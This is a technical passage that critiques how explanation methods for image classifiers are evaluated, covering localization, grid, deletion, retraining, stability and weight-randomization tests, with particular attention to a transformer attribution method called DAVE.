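A localization test assumes that the evidence is on the object, but a classifier may rely on the background. Suppose a model takes 60% of its evidence for "boat" from the hull and 40% from the water. A faithful map then gets an energy score of about 60%, while a map that wrongly assigns everything to the hull gets 100%. The faulty map would look better when the user most needs to know that the model relies on the water. The Routing Game may illustrate this, since the settings that put the most relevance on the object also made the map less faithful in pixel flipping.

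Boxes also have the opposite fault, because a map gets credit for highlighting background inside them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines and drew a box around each outline. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average and the outlines 18%, so about 70% of the area inside the boxes was background. A map that spread its positive scores evenly over such boxes would get a perfect energy score, even though most of those scores would fall on background.

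Such large boxes also make the original pointing game easy. A random pixel landed in the box about 60% of the time. On ViT-B/16, Input×Gradient and attention rollout both managed 64%, which is hardly better. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was in the box for 93% of the images, but only 56% of its total attribution was inside the outline. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score and an outline share of 51%. No method they scored against the outlines exceeded 60% on any model. (They took absolute values first, so evidence against the class counted too.)

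DAVE's energy scores need to be compared with this baseline. If the official boxes cover a similar area, Input×Gradient's 55% on ViT-B is no better than a uniform map's score, and DAVE's 79% is about halfway between that score and a perfect one. The official boxes may well be smaller, because a box drawn around a whole outline can enclose several separate objects and the space between them. Wróbel and colleagues could settle this by reporting the score of a uniform map, or of a control map that ignores the image.

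DAVE replaces a B-cos network's built-in explanation with an average over altered copies of the image. This average had a higher localization score, although it no longer exactly describes the network's computation on the original image. Localization scores can't show whether the average captures the evidence better, perhaps because it drops accidental details of one forward pass, or whether smooth maps on objects score well regardless of what the network did.

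### Why use a grid

The grid test avoids the problem of background by counting attribution to it as correct. If a model recognizes boats by the water, attribution to the water still counts because the water is in the boat's cell. Researchers build each grid from photographs of different classes that the model classifies with high confidence. Rao and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.99. Böhle and colleagues used the most confidently classified photographs of each class in 3×3 grids, where a uniform map scores 11%. A photograph that the model confidently labels "teapot" presumably contains little evidence for "boat", so researchers know which cell should contain the evidence for each class without having to decide which pixels belong to the object.

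This is a good argument, and it makes the grid scores the stronger part of DAVE's evidence. But what it says is "presumably" true can fail when classes share features. In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two cells showed different species of dog. Covering parts of the second dog changed the output for the first, so the model was using both. A faithful map would highlight both dogs and lose points for it. Rao and colleagues also found that many of the worst-scoring maps in their grid tests highlighted features in the wrong cell that the model might use.

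The grid is also out-of-distribution. ImageNet photographs seldom contain four unrelated scenes separated by straight seams. If the grid has to fit the 224×224 input that Wróbel and colleagues give for their models, each photograph shrinks to 112×112 pixels, or 7×7 patches, and none of the four objects is in the centre. A model that recognizes each photograph by itself may not recognize it in the grid, in which case the map is computed for a weak logit.

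Interaction between the cells of the grid is probably a bigger problem for vision transformers than for many convolutional networks. The networks in Rao and colleagues' study classify each location of the last feature grid and average the results, so distant cells have only a limited effect on each other. In a transformer, the class token divides its attention among the four photographs in every layer, and tokens in one cell can store information from another. A high grid score on a ViT shows that the attribution map separates the classes in a collage, but it is weaker evidence that a map of an ordinary photograph identifies the parts of the scene the model used.

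The grid test is also limited because it uses only confident, correct predictions. People often want attribution maps to find out why a model made a mistake, and the test doesn't measure how well the maps do that.

### Cutting the influence between cells

Rao and colleagues removed the uncertainty about shared features by changing the network so that other cells could not affect the output. In their stricter test, DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so any attribution to another cell is certainly wrong. They put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the model used it.

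They tested this on VGG11 and ResNet18 with 2,000 maps per method. The results differed greatly from those of the ordinary grid:

- Gradient methods were almost perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. In the ordinary grid, their positive scores at the pixels were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.
- Grad-CAM did worse than in the ordinary grid. It averages gradients over all locations, so it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could influence the output.
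- RISE did poorly in both tests. It hides random parts of the image, and pixels in other cells share the credit whenever they are visible together with the important ones.

Input×Gradient, one of the weakest methods in DAVE's grid test, passes the stricter DiFull test almost by construction. Its poor grid scores therefore don't prove that it assigns importance to pixels without influence. Its gradients may instead reflect real but tiny sensitivities across the whole grid, with mixed signs. Assigning importance to pixels without influence is a clear error, but it is the only kind DiFull detects, so a method can pass with a map that is useless inside the correct cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct scores within that cell.

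A milder version, DiPart, keeps the convolutional layers connected and separates only the final heads, so neighbouring photographs can influence a cell near its borders. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that on the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet152, gradient methods assigned scores only to a narrow strip around the correct cell.

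Neither design carries over easily to vision transformers. Separating only the heads would achieve little, because attention connects all the patches from the first layer. Full separation would require blocking attention between cells and giving each cell its own class token, which amounts to running the model on each of the four photographs separately. If DAVE shifted the whole grid in such a test, a strip of one photograph would move into the neighbouring cell, where the wrong head could process it, and some of the scores would end up on the wrong photograph. Transforming each photograph separately would avoid this.

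## Deletion tests and the distribution shift they cause

Localization tests only compare an attribution map with an object's position, while deletion tests check whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. Deletion tests remove pixels in order of their scores and record the model's output after each step. But removing pixels also makes the image unlike a normal photograph, and that alone can change the output.

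### Two removal orders

The usual deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The usual insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better. Some researchers also delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case a better ranking keeps the output high for longer.

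Suppose an image has four equal regions, and the model's probability for the class changes as follows:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

If straight lines join the points and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas are 0.26 and 0.69. Subtracting the first from the second gives a score of 0.43.

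If both tests use the same blank image, deleting the lowest-scoring regions first produces the same images as inserting the highest-scoring regions first, in reverse order, so the areas under the two curves are equal. With four regions, for example, three deletions leave only the top-scoring region, which is also the image after the first insertion.

When evidence is redundant, the same map can do well if the lowest scores are deleted first and badly if the highest scores are deleted first. For example, a model may recognize a dog from either its snout or its ear, while the map ranks the snout first and the ear last. The model still recognizes the dog after losing the ear, as the map predicts, but it also recognizes the dog after losing the snout, which the map ranks as most important.

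### DAVE's deletion curves

Wróbel and colleagues run a deletion test that sets the lowest-scoring pixels to zero first. They consider a flatter curve better, because the model then still recognizes the object without the pixels that the map ranks as unimportant. On ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III, DAVE has the flattest curve of the methods they compare. In the appendix, which adds DeiT and a B-cos transformer, they more cautiously describe DAVE as "among the flattest" and as competitive with the B-cos model's built-in explanation.

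The caption of the main plots mentions a higher area under the curve, but the preprint doesn't give the values. The ICML slides by Wróbel and colleagues also show this test only as plots. So it is hard to say how large DAVE's lead is, or whether it exceeds the variation between images.

Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first is an insertion test run in reverse, so it leaves out highest-first deletion. A map can do well for much of the curve by ranking the background below the object, even if it orders the object's own pixels badly. That ranking already improves its grid and energy scores.

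Wróbel and colleagues also use only the positive part of each map in all their measurements, so pixels that count against the class tie with irrelevant ones at zero. If a map instead ranked the opposing pixels last, deleting them first could raise the class probability. The area under the curve would then be larger without the curve being flatter, and the two descriptions of a good result would no longer agree.

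### Lost evidence or a strange image

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images differ from its training data. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most photographs. More than 80% of the original drop therefore came from the distribution shift.

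They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, even though these contained no information about the label. The ordinary deletion test would have rated this ranking as good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

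The fill can also add evidence. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Painting the black cat's fur black removes no evidence, and painting the rest of the image black may make the model more confident. The zero fill in DAVE's test is black if applied to the raw photograph and roughly mid-grey if applied to the normalized input, so which colour of object benefits depends on where the fill is applied.

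Vision transformers can drop the tokens of hidden patches instead, but this works only for whole patches and so doesn't suit a pixel-level ranking.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced a retraining test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train a network from scratch. The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. Testing 18 methods on three datasets, with five networks per setting, takes about 1,350 training runs.

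The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (which blocks negative signals at each ReLU) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

Retraining removes much of the distribution shift, but the test then evaluates a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But if accuracy barely falls, the original model may still have relied on those pixels. For the earlier classifier that recognizes horse photographs only by their watermark, a faithful map marks only the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, a new network learns to recognize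 the horses, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. This happens because ROAR measures whether a map finds all the useful information in the data, while an attribution map is supposed to show what one model used.

#### Negative scores leak information

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies another reason for ROAR's surprising results. When the test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, pixels with strongly negative scores remain until the end. These pixels often lie on the object, so a network that trains on the altered images can use them to recognize the class, and its accuracy stays high.

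A negative score on part of the object can be correct. Suppose the logits for "terrier" and "spaniel" are 2 and 0 without a certain patch of fur, and 3 and 3 with it. The fur raises the terrier logit but lowers the terrier probability from 0.88 to 0.50. A map that explains the probability should give the fur a negative score, even though the fur still helps to distinguish a terrier from unrelated classes such as "teapot". SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both ignore the sign, which may partly explain why they did so well in ROAR.

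Cai and colleagues reverse the order by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, and they count higher accuracy after training as better. They fine-tune only the final classification layer, using 10% of the data and a tenth of the usual training epochs, which makes this step about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the other layers don't change, the tested model also stays closer to the one the maps explain. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores first.

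On three small image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again scored worse than random under ROAR, while Integrated Gradients consistently came first in the new tests. The ImageNet experiment is more relevant here because it includes a vision transformer, Swin-T. The table gives the area between the accuracy curves of the two tests, so higher is better. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the images along the path.

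| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input×Gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On Swin-T, the three methods that average over noise or references do far better than the three that don't. This is good evidence that some kind of averaging helps on a transformer, although Cai and colleagues did not test DAVE's rotations and shifts. Expected Gradients also looks much better here than in Murphy and Shrestha's tests on ViT-B/16, where it did slightly worse than Integrated Gradients.

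Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure of Integrated Gradients on Swin-T. The method's straight path may pass through a long stretch where the gradients have saturated, or interactions between pixels may cancel along the path. For example, for $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with reference $(0,0)$, both gradients are zero along the whole path, so both inputs get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the line where both gradients are zero.

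#### Blurred maps score better

ROAR also rewards maps for being smooth. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random rankings on photographs of birds. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither contained any information about the model, but the rectangle lowered the retrained network's accuracy much more:

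| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing part, such as a wing. Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The count reflects only the direction of each difference, so many of the differences may be small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR10, where smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR performance to about the level of Grad-CAM.

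Smoothness could also affect DAVE's curves. If a speckled map ranks pixels all over the object as unimportant, the test fills the object with scattered zeros. The 0.5% accuracy that Hooker and colleagues measured shows how badly this can disrupt a network without retraining. With a smoother map, the test removes the background in large pieces and leaves the object intact. DAVE's advantage over Input×Gradient and SmoothGrad could therefore come partly from its maps being less speckled. That explanation works less well for its advantage over LeGrad and the method of Chefer and colleagues, whose enlarged patch maps are already smooth. Blurring the competing pixel maps before the test would show how much smoothness matters.

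### Filling the gaps cheaply

Retraining hundreds of networks is impractical for most researchers, so Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, instead changed how removed pixels are filled. Their method, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, mainly to hide which pixels are missing. If an attribution map marks a bird's exact outline and the test paints the bird grey, the silhouette still reveals the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to tell filled pixels from original ones and found the task much harder with their fill than with a fixed colour. On CIFAR10, the results with and without retraining agreed well enough that they dropped the retraining.

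ROAD still gives better scores to smooth attribution maps. Blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues. Averaging neighbouring pixels works well for filling in a single pixel, but it turns a large hole into a blurry patch that doesn't look like part of a photograph.

#### Deleting one patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune the model on images with one patch missing, so that such images are in-distribution for it. They then delete one patch at a time and check how well the patches' attribution scores match the drops in the output.

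When 23 attribution methods were ranked this way, models with built-in explanations did much better than standard ones, and Integrated Gradients could outperform Grad-CAM-like and perturbation methods. The sign of the attribution scores also mattered more than researchers had assumed, which is a reason to doubt tests that discard it, such as DAVE's.

Deleting one region at a time misses redundant evidence. In the earlier example of the snout, the ear and the grass, only deleting the grass changes the logit. The Shapley map would therefore score poorly, even though it credits the snout and ear, which the model relies on.

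#### Adversarial fills

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, take replacement values from an adversarial copy of the image, which they make by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. They copy the altered values into the image pixel by pixel, in both removal orders, and measure

$$\mathrm{ABC}=\frac{1}{K\,(a_0-a_{\text{end}})}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\ell_k-m_k),$$

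where $\ell_k$ and $m_k$ are the model's accuracies after $k$ steps with the least or most important features replaced first, $a_0$ is its accuracy on the original images and $a_{\text{end}}$ its accuracy once everything has been replaced.

The choice of fill changed which method scored best in all six domains tested, which covered images, sound and brain signals. For images, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM scored best with the adversarial fill, while Grad-CAM itself scored best with both zeros and neighbour-based filling. This is the paper's most useful result because it shows that a single deletion score depends partly on the fill.

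Hsieh and colleagues' evidence that the adversarial fill is less biased is weaker. They apply each fill to random maps and expect an ABC near zero. But the reverse of a random order is also a random order, so the two curves agree on average for every fill, however biased it is. A nonzero result mostly reflects sampling noise, which the formula magnifies when the denominator is small. They also check whether the two removal orders rank the attribution methods similarly. The adversarial fill gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings overall, but in only five of nine for images, against four for neighbour-based filling. As they note, the rankings can also be consistent but wrong.

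A fill built from gradients does not consistently favour gradient maps. The plain gradient came first for one kind of brain-signal map, but it was the least faithful method in the image examples.

### FUD

Zhu and colleagues' test, FUD, keeps the highest-scoring pixels, regenerates the rest with an image generator, and then measures the model's confidence in the original class. As in DAVE's test, higher confidence means a better map.

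FUD starts by filling the masked region with random noise. If $M$ is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for the others, the starting image is

$$x_T=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot\varepsilon,\qquad\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images step by step, then makes this image more realistic. It estimates the score function $\nabla\log P(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Zhu and colleagues describe the process with Langevin updates,

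$$x_{t-1}=x_t+c\,\nabla\log P(x_t)+\sqrt{2c}\;\varepsilon .$$

For a single pixel with a standard normal distribution, the score function is $-x$. If the pixel is at 3 and $c=0.1$, the update moves it to 2.7 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. After many such steps, the pixel's value follows the standard normal distribution. FUD instead uses a faster sampler with 100 steps, and after each step it copies the visible pixels back from the photograph to keep them unchanged.

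#### The push against the class

A good generator creates a problem of its own. If a dog's ear is visible, it may draw the rest of the dog and restore the evidence that the test has just removed. FUD therefore subtracts the classifier's gradient for the explained class $y$, and the hidden pixels follow

$$\nabla\log P(x)-\nabla\log P(y\mid x).$$

This amounts to dividing each image's probability by its class probability, $P(x)/P(y\mid x)$. Suppose two fillings are equally realistic, and the classifier gives them "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. FUD gives the second nine times the weight of the first. An equally realistic filling with a "dog" probability of 0.001 would get a hundred times the weight of the second. FUD is therefore designed to favor realistic fillings that the classifier does not associate with the class, not to estimate the model's average output given the visible pixels.

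This term could produce adversarial images, because attackers also follow a classifier's gradient against a class to make a model miss an object that people still see. Zhu and colleagues turn the term on only for the last 5% of the sampling steps, because the classifier's gradient is unreliable on noisy images. By then, a diffusion model has usually settled the layout of the picture and changes only fine details. The term is therefore unlikely to turn a dog into a bush, but it can still alter the texture in ways that mislead the classifier.

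They concede part of the problem when they explain that they don't test the unimportant pixels separately because the term would then "amplify adversarial effects". But they report no version of FUD without that term, and no check with a second classifier. If a second classifier still recognized the dog in images where the first had lost confidence, the change would probably be adversarial.

An experiment in the appendix adds to this concern. Zhu and colleagues tracked how well the classifier's confidence reflected the share of retained pixels. This measure stayed flat when the generator was used alone, then rose sharply once the term that pushes against the class was added. Much of the test's ability to distinguish images therefore seems to depend on the term most likely to cause artifacts.

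The paper also describes the term inconsistently. The derivation takes the gradient from the model being tested, but the settings list a separate pretrained classifier for steering the generator. If the separate classifier supplies the gradient, adversarial changes are less likely to transfer to the tested model. The pseudocode also reverses the condition, so it applies the term at the start of sampling instead of the end.

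#### How normal the images are

Zhu and colleagues ran FUD on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 attribution methods. They used a detector based on the size of the classifier's logits to check whether the filled images were in-distribution. The table gives the probability that the detector scores an altered image as further out of distribution than a normal photograph, so 0.5 is ideal.

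| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Single deletion (Hesse and colleagues) | 0.802 | 0.833 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.668 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect on both models, but they were still detectable, and on ViT-B/16 they were only slightly harder to detect than those from a 2024 protocol by Gevaert and colleagues. The comparison with single deletion is probably unfair, because Zhu and colleagues define strangeness relative to the original model, while Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the model so that the deletions become normal for it. The single-deletion images also differed from the originals about as much as those from ordinary deletion, which would be surprising if each lacked only one patch.

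This detector can't rule out adversarial images either. An attack often lowers one logit and raises another, and the detector may then fail to distinguish the image from a photograph that the model classifies confidently.

Zhu and colleagues also count it as a success that the filled images resemble the originals. When they removed half of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients, the structural similarity was 0.948, where 1 means identical. This high similarity suggests that very little information was lost. Integrated Gradients maps are speckled, so most missing pixels have visible neighbours, and the generator can restore them almost perfectly. The confidence would then stay high even if the ranking were poor. FUD may therefore favour speckled maps, the opposite of ROAR's bias towards smooth ones. A random ranking of scattered pixels would be a simple control, but the published results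 do not include one.

#### Changed rankings

FUD ranks the methods quite differently from insertion and deletion. In the table, BIG and AGI are path methods that use adversarial images as references, and LA and ISA are earlier methods by Zhu's group.

| Method | FUD (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG | 0.354 | 0.436 | 0.085 |
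| AGI | 0.319 | 0.444 | 0.057 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.313 | 0.345 | 0.053 |
| Guided IG | 0.310 | 0.332 | 0.048 |
| Plain gradient | 0.283 | 0.315 | 0.069 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.077 |
| LA | 0.268 | 0.520 | 0.054 |
| ISA | 0.232 | 0.568 | 0.101 |

ISA falls from first of the 11 methods in insertion to tenth in FUD, and LA falls from second to ninth. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a test in which their own methods do badly. But the plain gradient rises from tenth to fifth, and Integrated Gradients from seventh to third, as we would expect if the generator repairs speckled masks.

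Zhu and colleagues point out that FUD's curves fall more steadily than those of ordinary deletion. For Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16, a measure of how consistently confidence declines rose from 0.46 to 0.78. Erratic curves are a weakness of ordinary deletion, but a test with smooth curves can still rank methods wrongly. None of the 11 methods tested was specific to transformers, so FUD has not yet been used to compare DAVE, relevance propagation or attention maps. This comparison would be feasible, since FUD takes about four seconds per image on ViT-B/16, or a little over an hour to test one method on 1,000 images.

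### When the method and the test remove pixels in the same way

Every attribution method that uses a reference represents missing pixels in its own way. If a deletion test represents them the same way, the method has an advantage that has little to do with how well it explains the model.

Consider a penguin detector with two pixels and the logit $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2(1-x_2)$. The second pixel shows the penguin's back, and the logit rises as this pixel gets darker. At the image $(0.5,\,0)$ the logit is 2.5. Integrated Gradients gives the scores $(0.5,\,0)$ with a black reference and $(-0.5,\,2)$ with a white one. The table shows the logit after deleting the lower-scoring pixel, so a higher logit is better.

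| Fill used by the test | Map with black reference | Map with white reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| White | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Each map scores better when the test uses that map's reference. With the black fill, the map that ignores the penguin's back looks best, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing.

DAVE's test has this problem too. As with Input×Gradient, any input with the value zero gets a score of zero, and the test also fills deleted pixels with zero. If the test changes the same normalized values that DAVE multiplies, deleting these pixels leaves the image unchanged and the curve stays flat. With a map that scored such pixels as important, the test would delete others first and the curve would probably fall sooner. Input×Gradient and AttnLRP share DAVE's advantage because they also multiply by the input, but LeGrad and other attention-based methods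 don't. Few pixels are exactly zero, so the effect may be small, but pixels close to zero favor these methods in the same way.

Cai and colleagues argue the opposite, that the test should use the method's reference. A map with a black reference describes the difference between the photograph and a black image, so filling with another colour tests a different comparison. This argument is reasonable for checking whether a method computes what it is supposed to, but much less convincing for comparing methods. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to score best partly because its reference also defines removal in their test, and then took that result as evidence that the test works.

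The circularity is stronger when a method optimizes the test directly. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who optimized the deletion score by searching for the removal order that changes the prediction most. Such an order can score better than every attribution method without describing how the model normally works. It may only find the black squares that disrupt the prediction fastest. Izadi and colleagues also use insertion and deletion as their main measures of faithfulness. Their CAAP method inserts patch activations into a run on a blank image, so it resembles the insertion test used to evaluate it.

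More realistic fills don't necessarily solve this problem. BIG and AGI, the two best methods under FUD, explain an image by comparing it with adversarial images, and FUD may produce similar images because it pushes against the class. This similarity can't fully explain why BIG and AGI did best, because LA and ISA also use adversarial images and did poorly.

Using a fill that none of the compared methods relies on reduces the problem. So does evaluating with a separately trained model, as Covert and colleagues did to recheck ViT Shapley. For DAVE, the easiest check would be to repeat the deletion test with black, white, blurred and neighbour-based fills, in both removal orders, and report the areas under the curves. If DAVE kept its lead in all of these tests, the lead would be hard to attribute to any one fill.

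## Stability, randomization tests and benchmarks across models

Stability and randomization tests evaluate an attribution map by comparing it with a second map. In a stability test, the map should stay nearly the same when the image changes slightly and the prediction doesn't. A randomization test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, which should change the map completely. Neither test needs object outlines or replacement values for removed pixels, but a useless map can pass either one.

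### Measuring stability

A common measure is Max-Sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues described in 2019. It adds random noise $\xi_k$ to the image $x$ several times and records the largest relative change in the map $a$:

$$\max_k\frac{\left\|\psi(a(x+\xi_k))-\psi(a(x))\right\|}{\left\|\psi(a(x))\right\|}.$$

In *Playing the Network Backward*, $\psi$ divides the absolute value of each score by the largest absolute value. The test uses 50 noisy copies of the input, with each value changed by at most 0.2.

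Suppose three patches score $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$, and after some noise they score $(1,\,0,\,0.5)$. The difference has length 0.71 and the original map has length 1.12, so the sensitivity is their ratio, 0.63. Two maps of equal length that share no highlighted pixels would give 1.41. The plain gradient averaged 1.29 on ViT-B/16, so the worst of 50 small changes alters its map almost as much as moving all the highlights to different pixels would.

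A constant map has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. Making a map flatter also lowers its sensitivity. If we add 1 to every score in the example, the ranking of the patches stays the same, but the sensitivity falls from 0.63 to 0.26.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* measured Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 with three noisy copies per image. The three most stable methods, attention rollout (0.09), RISE (0.19) and SmoothGrad (0.70), also had the flattest maps, as measured by how concentrated the scores are. Rollout is barely better than a random pixel in the pointing game, so its stable maps give very little information about where the object is.

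The measure also ignores the model's output. If the noise changes the prediction, a faithful map may have to change with it.

### Why averaged maps are stable

Averaging over altered copies makes a map more stable whatever the model has learned. Let $\bar W(x)=\mathbb E_\tau[\tau^{-1}W(\tau x)]$ be an average over transformations $\tau$, and alter the image by another transformation $g$. After realignment the new map is

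$$g^{-1}\bar W(gx)=\mathbb E_\tau\left[(\tau g)^{-1}W(\tau g\,x)\right].$$

DAVE averages over altered copies of $x$, shifting the image by up to 22.4 pixels either way. Moving the image by 2 pixels beforehand only moves the range of shifts. The new range overlaps the old one by about 96%, so the two averages consist mostly of the same terms. This argument also applies to untrained networks.

Averaging over noise also makes maps more stable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight models. Averaging over rotations, shifts and flips, without noise, helps less when a map is already stable. In the Routing Game at $\tau=1$, it left Max-Sensitivity almost unchanged.

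Random sampling also adds some instability. Suppose the map from a single copy typically deviates from the mean map by as much as the mean map's length. Two DAVE runs on the same image, each with 50 fresh copies, will then differ by about $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 20%, of that length. Reusing the same random draws removes this difference in a test, but a user who runs the method twice may still see it.

### DAVE's consistency example

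Wróbel and colleagues say their experiments show that DAVE is more stable than existing methods. Their direct evidence is a figure comparing maps for DeiT-III before and after they rotate an image by 5 degrees and shift it 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. DAVE highlights the same features both times, while inconsistencies in the AttnLRP and LeGrad maps are marked in white.

The preprint gives no sensitivity score to go with these pictures. It also describes DAVE's flat deletion curves as stability, but those curves track the model's probability as pixels are removed, not how much the map changes. The rotation and noise tests also measure changes in the prediction.

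The example favours DAVE in two ways. First, the rotation and the two shifts all lie within the ranges that DAVE averages over. If we treat them as independent, the ranges before and after overlap by about 40%, which explains some of the consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Second, the vertical shift of 8 pixels is exactly half a patch, which is the hardest case for a patch-level method such as LeGrad.

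A fairer comparison would give AttnLRP and LeGrad the same 50 copies and report the rank correlation between realigned maps over many images. It should include changes outside DAVE's ranges, such as a 30-degree rotation or a 40-pixel shift, as long as they don't change the model's prediction.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the weight-randomization test in 2018. A researcher replaces the weights of one layer after another with random numbers, starting at the output, and compares the new attribution map with the original at each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. An edge detector would fail, for example, because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using the model.

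*Playing the Network Backward* applied this randomization test to DAVE on ViT-B/16 with 565 images. DAVE's own preprint does not report the test. The table compares the maps after the last step using two measures, the rank correlation of absolute scores and a comparison of edge directions in the two maps. For both measures, a value near zero means that the map depends on the weights.

| Method | Rank correlation | Edge similarity |
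| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| TransMM | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| LRP with γ rule | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| LRP with basic rule | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| DAVE | 0.178 | 0.323 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| Routing Game, $\tau=1$ | 0.454 | 0.469 |

DAVE's maps change a good deal, but they keep more of their structure than most competing methods' maps do. Its values are close to those of LRP with the basic rule, which makes sense because DAVE without averaging is nearly the same method.

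Part of the remaining similarity probably comes from multiplying by the image. A score has the form $w_ix_i$, so its logarithm is $\log|w_i|+\log|x_i|$. Randomization changes the first term but not the second. If the two terms vary equally across pixels, the log scores before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.5 even when the weights are unrelated. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad omit the multiplication, and their similarity is near zero. LRP with the γ rule doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it also multiplies by the image but has a rank correlation of only 0.027. Comparing DAVE's averaged weights before the multiplication would show how much of the 0.178 comes from the image.

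#### Objections to the test

The outcome depends on the similarity measure. KernelSHAP scores whole regions whose borders follow edges in the image. Changing the model does not move those borders, so KernelSHAP's edge similarity is 0.867, even though its pixel ranking changes almost as much as AttnLRP's.

*Playing the Network Backward* summarizes a broader objection from Binder and colleagues (2023) that some input structure and the scale of the activations can survive randomization that starts at the output. Similarity scores can then stay high for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. The paper therefore leaves out structural similarity, which many earlier tests used.

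The definition of full randomization also varies. In this experiment, LayerNorm, the position embeddings and the class token kept their trained values. According to the main description, the query, key and value matrices did too, but a later passage suggests that the heatmap test randomized them. If they stayed trained, heatmaps from DAVE and the Routing Game could be more similar before and after randomization, because both methods send all relevance through the attention values.

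Passing the test proves little in any case. A map of fresh random numbers would have a similarity near zero every time.

### Comparing paths instead of heatmaps

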